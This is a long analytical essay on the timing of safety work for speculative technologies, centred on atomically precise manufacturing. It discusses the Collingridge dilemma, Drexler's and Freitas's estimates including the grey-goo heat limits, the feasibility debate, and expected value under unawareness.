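# When to Start Safety Work on Technologies That Are Hard to Predict, with Nanotechnology as the Main Case

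## The question, the technology and the timing problem

People worry about the safety of some technologies long before anyone can build them. Advanced nanotechnology is one of the oldest examples. In 1986 the American engineer Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, a popular book about molecule-sized machines that could build almost anything the laws of nature allow, and people have warned about such machines ever since. Nobody has built one, and scientists have not settled whether anyone could. Nobody can say with much confidence what the first working versions would do or when they would appear.

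Some people argue that preparation must begin before a powerful technology exists, because research, laws and international agreements take years and the technology may arrive first. Others argue that nobody can prepare usefully for something so undefined, and that alarm about imaginary machines drives money and talent away from good research. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a profile by 80,000 Hours, a group that advises people on careers with large social impact, lists reasons on each side. The harm could be very large, and hardly anyone works on preventing it. But it may be too early for any work to change the outcome, clear warning signs will probably appear before the technology does, and clumsy early efforts could put better people off the subject later.

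In *A forensics of wishing*, Nordmann (2010) complained that researchers now treat anything that does not contradict the known laws of nature as a technical possibility. That leaves an endless list of candidates for study, and the people who study them may lend credibility to far-fetched schemes just by taking them seriously.

### Thinking early and restraining early

Much of this debate conflates two claims. One is that early safety thinking is worthwhile, where safety thinking means research, monitoring and planning about a technology's dangers before it exists, without limiting its development. The other is that early restraint is worthwhile, where restraint means any measure that slows, limits or stops a technology's development or use. A person can consistently accept the first claim and reject the second, because a few researchers cost little, while a moratorium can deprive everyone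 of the technology's benefits for as long as it lasts.

Ben Snodin's *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* (2022) comes close to this position. (EA is effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good.) Snodin, a researcher with a relevant doctorate, suggested very tentatively that within three years two or three people should be spending at least half their time on the subject. Over the previous five years, it had received perhaps the equivalent of one half-time post or less. The researchers would try to narrow down when the technology might arrive, watch for signs of faster progress, and plan, none of which would limit anyone's laboratory work.

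He also advised against speeding up the technology. Its effects could be very good or very bad, a faster pace may be hard to reverse, and people who wait can learn more before they choose. Choosing not to speed it up is weaker than restraining it, since everyone else can still go at their own pace.

The two claims are connected in some ways. Safety researchers who find a serious danger give an argument to people who want limits, and their warnings may scare off funders even if no law is passed. 80,000 Hours warns of the opposite effect, that raising interest in APM could bring it forward, which would be harmful if the technology turned out to be bad on balance. So early thinking takes few resources, but it can still do some harm.

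Objections to restraint don't always apply to research. The objection that delay leads to deaths counts against restraint but not against a small research group. The objection that we know too little to do anything useful applies to both, but probably more strongly to restraint, because a legislator who wants to stop something has to say what to stop.

### What atomically precise manufacturing would be

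Atomically precise manufacturing (APM), called "molecular manufacturing" in older texts, is a proposed way of using nanoscale machines to assemble small molecules into large products with nearly every atom in its designed place. Drexler described the mature version to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, for its brief investigation *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015). A programmable "nanofactory", the size of a desktop machine or larger, would take in small molecules made of common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon. Arrays of tiny devices with their own motors and gearboxes would hold the molecules and bring reactive ones together at chosen places in a chosen order. A data file would set the design, as it does for a 3D printer. Chemists who work in solution lack this control because their molecules drift about and react when they happen to meet.

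APM is very different from most of what is now called nanotechnology. The official US definition covers the understanding and control of matter at about 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). It includes nanomaterials, which have structure at that scale and are already on the market, such as carbon nanotubes. It also includes scanning tunnelling microscopes, which can push single atoms around a surface, and DNA origami, in which strands of DNA fold themselves into designed shapes. Open Philanthropy excluded all of these from APM because nobody can use them to manufacture large objects by following a programme. Its staff also knew of arguments that APM could cause a global catastrophe. The only other nanotechnology for which they knew of such arguments was the more loosely defined "molecular nanotechnology" of Drexler's first book. Drexler told them that APM does not include a "universal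 assembler" able to make any possible object, an idea many of his critics had attacked.

"APM" still covers a wide range of machines, and people arguing about it can easily have different ones in mind. Snodin therefore split it into three grades, each more demanding than the last.

| Grade | What it requires | Known example |
|---|---|---|
| Core APM | Atomically precise nanoscale machinery that mechanically assembles small molecules into useful, atomically precise products | Ribosomes |
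| Complex APM | Highly complex machinery with very stiff parts, which works in a vacuum at many operations per second and feeds larger and larger assembly systems, so that products can come in many sizes | None |
| Consequential APM | Complex APM that makes a wide range of complex, very high-performance products for at most $1000 per kilogram, and makes its own weight in product within 3 days | None |

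Ribosomes are the molecular machines in living cells that join amino acids into proteins. Both the ribosomes and the proteins are atomically precise, so advocates cite them to show that core APM already exists in nature and is therefore possible. The example doesn't extend to complex APM, which calls for stiff parts in a vacuum, whereas a ribosome is soft, works in water and makes one family of products. Snodin says that no such natural proof exists for the two higher grades, and whether anyone could build them remains in dispute.

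The technology's effect on society depends mostly on the thresholds in the last grade. A thousand dollars per kilogram would be expensive for steel but very cheap for computer chips. Snodin gives several reasons why a working system might reach these thresholds. Small, stiff parts that move short distances can cycle very fast, and an enormous number of them fit in a cubic centimetre. The factory could make its own building blocks from cheap raw materials, and it could copy itself, which would make the factory cheap too.

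Machinery that copies itself can multiply quickly. If one kilogram of it makes its own weight in new machinery every three days, and feedstock and energy hold out, there will be about a tonne after a month and about a thousand tonnes after two. Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) proposed even faster growth, with production systems that double their capital stock in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours). Snodin's three-day threshold is deliberately weaker than such claims, but even at that rate a small workshop could become a large industry within three months.

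### The hopes and the fears

The hoped-for benefits come from cheap, precise and flexible production. 80,000 Hours mentions better batteries and solar cells, devices that remove carbon dioxide from the air, medical devices about the size of human cells, and goods made from almost any waste. *Nanosystems* adds far stronger materials and computers that perform 10 million billion instructions per second per watt.

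Weapons are the main concern. Snodin thinks that if many people owned such factories, and governments failed to control what the factories made, individuals might be able to produce nuclear weapons, dangerous pathogens or worse. Even if only governments had the machines, they could build new weapons that put humanity at greater risk than nuclear and biological weapons do today. Open Philanthropy stressed that an extremely small manufacturing base could produce new weapons quickly, cheaply and in large numbers.

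Grey goo is the best-known fear about APM, but it is a narrower one. It is a hypothetical accident or attack in which self-replicating machines consume the living world to copy themselves. Open Philanthropy concluded that someone would have to design such machines deliberately, and was highly uncertain whether anyone could. Snodin classes grey goo among the weapons that a state might build. He also notes that it is the only danger on his list that needs new nanoscale devices as the product, while the rest need only a very good factory. Showing that grey goo is impossible would therefore not rule out the other dangers.

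Faster computers would be useful in themselves, but they could also bring forward very powerful AI, with its own dangers. Snodin tentatively guesses that this effect would come before the weapons.

States keep nuclear and biological weapons partly because they have nothing better. With APM, they might build weapons that are more strategically useful and less likely to cause a global catastrophe, and might then give up the older ones. Snodin finds this as plausible as the darker outcome. He puts the chance of very dramatic effects at around 70% if the technology arrives within twenty years and before transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. But he cannot say whether those effects would be good or bad on balance, and 80,000 Hours is also unsure. This uncertainty is a problem for restraint, because a ban might block a technology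 that would have made the world safer. It is much less of a problem for early thinking, since a large part of that work is finding out whether the effects would be good or bad.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave the timing problem its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains that he began from two conditions for avoiding a technology's harms. Someone must know that the technology has or will have harmful effects, and someone must be able to change it to avoid them. Collingridge thought the two conditions seldom hold at the same time. He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and by the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive.

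His example was the motor car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could have foreseen smog, leaded petrol or the drain on oil reserves. Those harms are now well known, but changing the system takes decades.

Collingridge calls what happens in between entrenchment. Other technologies come to depend on the new one, so changing it means changing them too. People also acquire a stake in it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes how groups with an interest in a technology's survival gather around it and resist control. For the car, these groups would include car makers, oil companies and commuters in distant suburbs.

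People often confuse this dilemma with the simpler complaint that innovation moves faster than law. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) treats the dilemma as, in a sense, a restatement of that "pacing problem". APM shows why the two are worth distinguishing. Progress towards it has been very slow for decades, so legislators have had plenty of time, but they still do not know what they would be legislating about.

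The dilemma affects the two claims above differently. Missing knowledge is a reason against early restraint, because a regulator who cannot foresee the harm cannot choose the right limit. It is a weaker reason against early study, which is meant to reduce that ignorance. That the technology becomes harder to control later is a reason to do something early, even if only to watch for when it starts to become entrenched. Collingridge favoured decisions that are easy to reverse.

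### Testing its assumptions

Writers on responsible innovation often cite Collingridge's dilemma, but Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that few of them engage with his arguments in any depth. An exception is Liebert and Schmidt (2010), who found in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* that the dilemma rests on assumptions about time, knowledge and power, and doubted all three.

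Collingridge pictured innovation as a line that runs from science through development to the market. Liebert and Schmidt object that he never defines "early" and "late" precisely, and that a line leaves out chance, feedback and the people involved. APM illustrates the first objection. Snodin counts protein engineering, DNA nanotechnology and scanning probe microscopy among the fields that matter most for APM, but nobody can tell by looking at a protein laboratory whether it is an early stage of APM or plain biology that will never lead there.

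The timing problem remains even if development does not follow a straight line. *Ambivalences at the core of the scientific-technological dynamic* (2018), by the same two authors, argues that basic research and technology development have largely merged, so flaws built in at the start take effect sooner and later attempts to correct them hardly ever succeed. It therefore calls for assessment to start radically early. The history of APM so far fits this argument poorly. Snodin expects a long period of development with clear warning signs, which would leave more room to wait than the paper suggests.

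For unbuilt technologies, the assumption about knowledge matters most, and the critics have a good case against it in general. Collingridge used "knowledge" mainly to mean factual predictions of consequences. Liebert and Schmidt reply that a research programme's purposes and technical potential can be examined from the start. Schmidt (2022), in *Technology and the future*, adds that many new technologies build on older ones or combine them, so much of the relevant knowledge already exists. Croy makes a similar point with the electric car. It was new in 1990, but people could forecast its effects far better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car, so prediction is a matter of degree. He also makes a point that should trouble both camps. Under complete ignorance, there is no reason to prefer one path of development to another, so anyone who argues for caution is already relying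 on some prediction.

Forty years of regulation partly support the critics. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, most of the big successes in environmental and safety policy involved familiar mechanisms of harm, even where the technology was new. A new engine, for example, still emits known pollutants. Some of APM's dangers are familiar in this way. A nuclear weapon made in a nanofactory would destroy a city just as an ordinary one does; the difference is that more people would be able to make one.

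But the same article also describes what regulators handle badly, including harms with newly identified causes, harms that depend on how people and governments react, and technologies whose capabilities are "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined". APM fits that description well. Collingridge overstated how little anyone can know about a new technology, but APM is one of the cases where he comes closest to being right.

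Schippl (2024), in *Technology assessment and the governance of automated vehicles*, asks whether governments that struggle with self-driving cars lack knowledge of the future or a view of what they want from the cars. If not knowing what they want is also a problem for APM, some useful early work can be done without a forecast.

On the problem of power, Collingridge imagined a controller who stands outside the technology and adjusts it. Liebert and Schmidt object that this overlooks the researchers, funding agencies and programme managers who shape a technology every day, and who can do so long before a parliament takes notice. Relying on these insiders is an attractive idea, but it requires them to know what they are building. Snodin's impression is that most researchers in the relevant fields have never heard of APM. He guesses that well-directed work on advanced nanotechnology receives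 $10–100 million a year, most of it at two projects. Those two teams would be easy to consult, but the much larger number of chemists and biologists whose results might one day make APM possible do not think of themselves as working on it.

Control from outside has also done better than Collingridge expected. He saw nuclear power as the clearest case of his dilemma, but *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts it as a success. The article puts the projected radiation deaths from the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima at about zero. Chernobyl was far worse, with roughly 35 early deaths and about 4,000 projected from cancer, though coal-fired power stations killed more than that every year in the United States alone. The article attributes the success to several layers of safety equipment and a small number of plants run by competent operators. With cheap, self-copying desktop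 factories, regulators would have to oversee many sites and many operators.

Nordmann doubts that anyone should try to solve the dilemma. He argues that people act only in the present and that the idea of shaping the future is a conceit. Societies learn by trying something, watching what happens and adjusting. This seems right as a description of how most technologies, including cars and power stations, became tolerable. But learning this way depends on early mistakes being small enough to correct, and people who fear APM doubt that they would be.

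## How far the capabilities of an unbuilt technology can be bounded

Physics puts lower and upper bounds on what an unbuilt machine could do, though nobody can predict exactly what it will do. An engineer can design a machine on paper using only well-tested physics and cautious assumptions. If the design is sound, later engineers could do at least that well, so the design's performance is a lower bound. Energy, waste heat, raw materials and speed of movement limit every machine, however well designed, and those limits set an upper bound.

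The floor and the ceiling can be orders of magnitude apart. A cautious designer gives up performance at every step to be sure that the machine would work, while someone calculating a ceiling assumes perfect engineering in everything except the limit in question. For example, Drexler estimated that APM would release about 100 megajoules of waste heat per kilogram of product with methods he could readily envisage, and perhaps 0.1 megajoules if almost every chemical step were reversible. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, considered both figures when he estimated how quickly grey goo could consume the living world. His answer was less than a day or more than a year, depending on which figure he used.

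### A floor from exploratory engineering

Drexler calls his method exploratory engineering. It uses established physics to show the minimum that a future machine could do, even though no one can build it yet. His precedent is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian who worked out, decades before the first spaceflight, that rockets could reach space.

The method works best on machines that are easy to analyse, which may be the hardest to make. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), Drexler described a gradient between "soft" and "hard" nanotechnology. Soft devices, which assemble themselves from biological molecules in water, are hard to design but fairly simple to make with current techniques. Hard devices, made of stiff materials such as diamond, are simple to design, but nobody can make them yet. *Nanosystems* is mostly about hard devices. Drexler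 said its arguments were more conservative than those in *Engines of Creation* and covered a smaller range of materials and products.

Open Philanthropy lists the book's main claims. Programmable devices would position reactive molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, less than the width of an atom. Each device would perform more than a million operations a second. Together they would assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, and a production system could double in the same time. Structural parts would withstand tensions above 5 × 10¹⁰ pascals, far more than any steel can bear.

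The speed claims are at least consistent with one another. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. A device that adds one atom per operation, a million times a second, adds 10¹⁰ atoms in 10,000 seconds, so building a kilogram in that time would take about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices. Drexler's molecular manipulator arm has about 4 million atoms, so that many arms would weigh less than half a gram, leaving plenty of room for their supports, power supplies and controls. But nobody has built an arm to test whether it could reliably make a million bonds a second.

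*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes Drexler's factory as a population of specialized devices. None can reproduce alone, but together they can make every part of another factory. So a very short doubling time doesn't require free-roaming machines that gather material from their surroundings, like those in the grey goo scenario.

An analysis like this describes a finished factory and omits much of what a planner would want to know, including how to build the first one. The factory's parts would be easiest to make with another factory of the same kind, which the first builders would not have.

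It also gives no date. The economist Robin Hanson, in *My Critique Of Drexler*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, admires *Nanosystems* and expects to find little in it that is very wrong. But he points out that its conclusions are consistent with steady technical progress for a few more centuries, or progress at a tenth of the present rate for millennia. He guessed, 27 years after *Engines of Creation*, that researchers had come 10–30% of the way, which would leave one to three centuries at a steady pace. He finds no argument in Drexler's work for a sudden arrival, only the observation that a finished factory would work quickly. The speed of arrival matters for safety because many military fears about APM depend on one country quickly pulling far ahead.

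Physics can partly bound the cost of a nanofactory. Drexler suggested that one might need five or ten times the thermodynamic minimum of energy, and Hanson agrees that running costs would usually end up near the cost of energy, cooling and raw materials. These estimates don't cover the research needed to build the first factory, and Open Philanthropy left the cost of that research as an open question.

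### A ceiling on grey goo

Freitas, then a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, wanted to know how fast self-copying machines could turn the biosphere into more of themselves. He started with the supply of material. Living things contain about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of carbon and are about 23% carbon by weight, so their total mass is about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. Machines made mainly of carbon could therefore reach a total mass of about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms.

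Freitas also estimated how fast a machine could copy itself. He calculated that the simplest self-copying machine, with two of Drexler's arms and a small computer, would need about 70 million atoms. If each arm placed a million atoms a second, building a copy would take at least 35 seconds, and Freitas allowed about 100 seconds. The fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes to copy themselves. Arms that moved a hundred times faster might cut the machine's copying time to one second, but he thought this was probably unachievable because they would run too hot and make too many errors.

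If each machine continuously helps build more, the total mass after time *t* is the starting mass multiplied by e^(t/τ), where τ is the copying time. Growing from one machine to 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, the mass of the biosphere, takes about 76 copying times. If copying takes 100 seconds, the machines would consume the biosphere in 7,600 seconds, or about two hours.

Freitas then looked for limits that would slow this down. Machines drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second would need about a month to cover the Earth from one place, but an attacker who released them at 10,000 evenly spaced sites could cut that to six hours. Scarce raw materials could also slow copying. Drexler's designs contain a much higher proportion of sulphur than living things and rock do, so copying could take up to 41 times as long, though a designer might find a substitute.

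Waste heat is a much tighter limit. The Earth loses heat by radiating it into space, and it radiates faster as it warms. If the machines give off heat *E* in their last round of copying, the shortest time that round can take without pushing the Earth's temperature above *T* is

t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − S)

Here R is the Earth's radius, σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, and ε measures how well the surface radiates, which Freitas set at 0.97. S is the incoming sunlight that turns to heat, about 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts. The denominator is the extra heat the Earth can shed at temperature T.

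### Checking the 20 months

Freitas's best-known result is that grey goo would need about 20 months to consume the Earth's biomass if it warmed the planet by only about 4 °C. In his simplified model, which ignores greenhouse gases, the Earth's temperature without any machines is 281 kelvin, or about 8 °C. At 285 kelvin, the Earth radiates about 10¹⁶ watts more. Freitas estimated that the goo would release 100 megajoules of heat per kilogram of biomass, or 5 × 10²³ joules for all 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. Dividing this heat by the extra watts gives 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 19 months, so his arithmetic is correct.

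His inputs are less secure. Drexler's figure of 100 megajoules is for each kilogram of finished product, but Freitas applied it to every kilogram of biomass, although he expected only about 23% of the biomass to become machines. Applying it only to the machines lowers the heat to about 1.2 × 10²³ joules and the time to between four and five months. The lower heat figure also fits his energy supply better, since he estimated that burning the entire biosphere would release only about 10²³ joules. Machines that gave off five times as much heat would have to get most of that energy from sunlight, which warms the ground anyway.

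The paper is also inconsistent by a factor of two. For a faster case, Freitas doubled the length of the last round of copying to allow for earlier rounds, even though his heat figure already covered all the biomass, but he didn't double it for the 20 months. His results for the last round show that these corrections matter less than the energy wasted per kilogram.

| Average temperature of the Earth | 100 MJ/kg | 10 MJ/kg | 0.1 MJ/kg |
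|---|---|---|---|
| 12 °C (about 4 °C of warming) | 19 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 27 °C | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 100 °C (water boils) | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

Each column shows a tradeoff between speed and secrecy. Machines that work faster heat the planet and are easier to detect, while machines that stay cool take longer, which leaves more time to find them. Freitas recommended constant infrared satellite surveillance for hot spots. He concluded that watchful authorities could detect every kind of attack he had examined, and do so early enough to respond.

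In a mailing-list post, *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) welcomed the numbers but rejected that conclusion. He first objected to the figure of 100 megajoules. Freitas had defended it by arguing that early machines would be inefficient, and that a machine able to digest every kind of living matter would have to be complex. Finney replied that Drexler's estimate was for systems whose designers were not trying to save energy, whereas an attacker who wanted to stay hidden would try hard to save it. By Freitas's own figures, plants already manage about 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon. Finney noted that at 10 megajoules, one scenario that Freitas put at seven months would take about three weeks.

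McCluskey (2000), in *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, found a different weakness, which is that goo doesn't have to convert all the biomass to destroy it. A machine could turn a tenth of what it ate into copies and store the rest in a "stomach", which would let the destruction spread about ten times faster for the same heat. The useful limit would be the least energy needed to kill living things, which Freitas didn't calculate.

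In the case that warms the Earth to 27 °C, the heat limit also slows the machines only once their total mass reaches about 50 million tonnes. Well-dispersed machines that copied themselves every 100 seconds could grow from one machine to that mass in under two hours. A limit on the destruction of the whole biosphere is therefore a poor guide to how much damage one region might suffer before anyone reacted.

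Freitas's own airborne case is even less reassuring. He imagined solar-powered dust that multiplies using carbon from the air and blocks sunlight. If the particles were the smallest that could survive ultraviolet light long enough to keep multiplying, the dust would block 1% of sunlight after about 1.85 days and all of it after two days. Observers who noticed it only at 1% would have about three and a half hours before it blocked all sunlight. More sensitive dust monitors might detect it far earlier. He proposed clearing the air with fleets of tiny robots trailing nets, released from a million sites. One sweep of the atmosphere would take about a day, but the robots would need to be ready in advance.

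Both critics thought Freitas had treated detection as the hard part. McCluskey gave AIDS, wildfires and invasions as examples of threats where early warning often isn't enough. Finney pointed to Freitas's sketch of a defence in which about 10²¹ robots visit every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth once a year. Anyone who could build such a defence would be far more advanced than an attacker whose machines waste more energy than plants do.

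An upper limit on capability is weak where it depends on how good the engineering is, and much stronger where machines would fall far short of the energy they need. Freitas calculated that radioactivity in ordinary rock supplies less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, while existing designs for nanomachines need at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre. Better design is unlikely to close a more than hundred-billion-fold gap, so machines that consume the Earth's crust using the energy in the rock are not a serious worry.

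The heat limit also has little bearing on the other dangers of APM. Open Philanthropy guessed that the most worrying military uses would include new kinds of drones and centrifuges for enriching uranium. A factory that made these might use no more energy than an ordinary factory.

### The dispute over feasibility

All of this assumes that the floor is real, which many scientists have doubted. The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry. In *Scientific American* in September 2001, he raised what he called the "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" problems, according to Chemical & Engineering News (C&EN), which published his exchange with Drexler in 2003. Smalley argued that to control a reaction atom by atom, a machine would need several fingers in a space about a nanometre across. The fingers would not fit, because they are themselves made of atoms, and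 an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off.

Drexler replied in 2003 in an open letter on the website of the Foresight Institute, which he had co-founded to promote nanotechnology. He said that his assemblers had no such fingers and, like enzymes and ribosomes, didn't need them. They would bring reactive molecules together in the right positions, and the molecules would then react through ordinary chemistry. This answers the objection to the machines in *Nanosystems*, but Smalley's misreading was partly understandable, because *Engines of Creation* had described assemblers that could bond atoms in virtually any stable pattern and had used the phrase "universal assembler" in a section heading.

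Smalley then changed his argument, saying that if the machines worked like enzymes, they would need water, which would limit what they could make. In a June 2004 letter to C&EN, reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that he had heard of scientists who endorsed Smalley's conclusions, but none would endorse the claim that controlled chemical synthesis requires water. Drexler had the stronger argument on this point, since chemists run many controlled reactions without water, but that didn't show that a dry factory could work at the speeds he claimed. None of the people Open Philanthropy later interviewed suggested that the exchange had settled whether APM was feasible.

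Two official bodies briefly examined the question. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, said in a 2004 report with the Royal Academy of Engineering that it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. But Open Philanthropy found only two pages on the subject in the report. Those pages cited the letters between Drexler and Smalley, one paper that Drexler had co-written and the opinion of a Harvard chemist, and they seemed to be about the assemblers of *Engines of Creation*. The report is therefore good evidence that mainstream scientists weren't interested, but weak evidence that the factories in *Nanosystems* cannot work.

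The US National Research Council looked more closely in 2006, at the request of Congress, though in only four pages. Its committee identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but did not accept them as a forecast. It said that the range of reactions a system could perform, its error rates, its speed and its thermodynamic efficiency "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". Speed and efficiency are the two inputs that matter most in Freitas's calculation, so the committee's doubts about the lower bound also apply to the upper bound on grey goo.

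The committee also explained that Drexler's work was hard to judge because his question belonged neither to scientists, who look for new knowledge, nor to engineers, who usually design things that can be built soon. An article on Nanotechnology Now similarly says that scientists have little interest left in a theory once it is reliable enough for engineers to use. The committee recommended funding experiments to test parts of the theory. That seems the right response, since nobody can find a mistake in the design or test it as a whole.

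In 2014 and early 2015 Open Philanthropy interviewed five people who knew the field, and they were more favourable. Most thought some form of APM was plausible in principle, but they disagreed about which form. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham, thought it could work only with a limited range of materials. This may not contradict Drexler, whose own list of materials is limited. Drexler and Chris Phoenix, another advocate, said a dangerous or transformative version might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The other three thought it was further away. Drexler did not expect it within ten years, because nobody was making that effort, so its absence today doesn't show that he was wrong.

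The interviewees also thought that close observers would be very unlikely to miss a sudden jump in dangerous capabilities, unless a government developed them in secret. This is useful evidence about warning time, but it comes from only five people, two of them leading advocates. The investigator disclosed having worked with Drexler. Open Philanthropy did not assess the technical arguments in detail.

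### From soft machines to hard ones

Richard Jones, then a physicist at Sheffield and the author of a book on biological nanotechnology, made the most useful objection. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, he agrees with Drexler that cells are full of molecular machines. But he argues in *NanoDebate* (2005) that these don't prove Drexler's machines would work, for the same reason that ribosomes don't prove complex atomically precise manufacturing is possible. Natural machines are floppy and operate amid Brownian motion, the constant jostling of molecules in a warm liquid.

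Drexler wants to start with soft machines and work towards hard ones. His first step would be a kind of 3D printer, precise to about a nanometre, that builds with biological molecules in water. Tiny stepper motors would move its head, which would uncover chosen spots on a surface so that passing molecules could stick there. Heat would shake the printer too much for it to place small molecules accurately, but it could build a somewhat better machine, which could then build a better one still. Later machines would carry molecules to the right place mechanically while still letting Brownian motion turn them the right way round. Designers would stop using water only once they had replaced everything it does.

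This is a reasonable plan, but its last stages lack detail. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that he had not written extensively about the change from wet systems to dry ones. Jones thinks it completely unclear how anyone would make that change, though he could not rule it out on specific technical grounds. If he is right, people might be unable to build the machines they can confidently analyse for a very long time. *Nanosystems* would still describe something physics allows, but it would be little help to anyone deciding whether to prepare for APM arriving within a few decades.

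### Technical progress to 2026

The soft end of the gradient has advanced most. In 2024 David Baker shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins by computer, and designers can now often choose a shape and have software propose a protein that folds into it. This eases Drexler's main difficulty at that end, which was designing soft machines, but the designed proteins are still soft.

DNA nanotechnology can produce larger parts. *Nano-solutions for the 21st century* (Drexler and Pamlin, 2013) shows a self-assembled biological structure of about half a million atoms, roughly an eighth as many as in Drexler's manipulator arm. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) describes boxes, gears and rotors that other researchers have made from folded DNA, and structures that change shape when the acidity or temperature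 changes. One small batch can contain 10¹² copies of a structure.

A typical flat DNA structure has about 200 places where a chemist can attach something, spread over 8,000 to 10,000 square nanometres. These places are about 6 or 7 nanometres apart, whereas *Nanosystems* calls for control to within 0.1 nanometres. The molecules attached there can be atomically precise, so DNA could serve as a frame for finer parts. These results make the first printer in Drexler's plan more likely to be achievable, but the speed and error rate of a hard factory remain as uncertain as before.

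Scanning probe microscopes can already rearrange a silicon surface atom by atom. Shvydun and colleagues report that researchers have used them to make wires, logic gates and experimental parts for quantum computers. This is good evidence that people can control chemistry on a stiff material with atomic precision. It is much weaker evidence for Drexler's production figures, because a probe is enormous compared with what it makes. Even if one probe could place a million atoms a second, it would need more than a trillion years to assemble a kilogram of carbon.

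Shvydun and colleagues also consider scaling up to be the main barrier. They are more confident than most about forecasting the field, but they count DNA origami and tiny metal catalysts as atomically precise manufacturing, and neither meets Open Philanthropy's definition. If the same term covers these technologies and nanofactories, progress in drug delivery or electronics can look like progress towards a nanofactory.

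In 2026 the Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology* page offered funding for projects that use AI to advance molecular nanotechnology. It listed the 2025 winners of the institute's Feynman Prizes for the field as Nicola Marzari, who uses quantum mechanics to simulate materials, and Ben Feringa, who makes molecular motors. Better simulations could expose mistakes in a design like Drexler's before anyone tries to build it, and better motors would help with soft machines.

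Neither supplies the figures that the National Research Council said nobody could predict. Getting them would require building a device that repeatedly adds molecules to a stiff, three-dimensional object, then measuring its speed and how often it fails. If a soft machine had made the device, the result would also begin to answer Jones.

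## Deciding when some outcomes cannot be foreseen or given probabilities

Nobody has made those measurements, so a funder or government making a decision about APM today has to do so without them. How serious this is depends on what is missing. A gambler at a roulette wheel knows every possible outcome and its probability. Economists call this risk. Someone asked whether two countries will be at war in fifty years knows the possible answers but cannot reliably give them probabilities. Economists usually call this uncertainty. Under unawareness, the decision maker cannot even list every outcome that might occur. The engineers who introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930 were in that position. They wanted a gas that would not burn or poison anyone, and they found one. Chemists did not suggest until 1974 that it could damage the ozone layer.

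APM involves both uncertainty and unawareness. Some possible outcomes are widely recognized, such as cheap solar cells, new weapons and grey goo. These have no agreed probabilities, since Open Philanthropy's *Atomically precise manufacturing* found little consensus on whether, how or when anyone could build the technology. Any list of outcomes is also bound to be incomplete, because the effects of a general-purpose factory depend on what people choose to make with it. Physical limits can rule out a few of the listed outcomes, but they can't be used to identify the ones nobody has thought of.

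### Where expected value strains

The standard rule for choosing under risk is to maximise expected value. The decision maker multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. Many decision theorists apply the same rule under uncertainty, using personal estimates in place of known probabilities, as Snodin did when he put the chance of very dramatic effects at around 70%. Under unawareness, the decision maker can also reserve some probability for outcomes that nobody has listed, which philosophers call a catch-all.

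Suppose that the outcomes a planner can list for some project have an average value of +5, and that she keeps 5% of the probability for the catch-all. If the unlisted outcomes have an average value of *x*, the project's expected value is

0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × *x* = 4.75 + 0.05*x*

The project breaks even when *x* is −95, so she should go ahead only if the unlisted outcomes are better than that on average. Estimating the +5 may have taken years of careful work, but the choice still depends on *x*, which nobody knows. The 5% is also a guess. If she reserved 1%, the break-even value would be −495, and at 10% it would be −45.

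This hardly matters for most projects. A new office chair, for example, is very unlikely to have unlisted harms nineteen times as large as its benefits. But APM could change every industry and every army, so its unlisted effects, good or bad, could plausibly be that large.

One option is to set *x* to zero, assuming that surprises are as likely to be good as bad. That is still an estimate, and it could be too high or too low. Developers search hard for benefits and advertise them, while fewer people search for harms, so the outcomes left off the list may be mostly bad. On the other hand, users often find benefits that no inventor expected, and APM's critics have had forty years to list its harms.

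### The dismal theorem

The unlisted outcomes in that example had an average, but Weitzman (2009) showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that a sum of this kind can fail to have a finite value. He called this result the dismal theorem. He was writing about global warming, but he also named nanotechnology among about half a dozen "nightmare scenarios" whose worst cases might be comparable.

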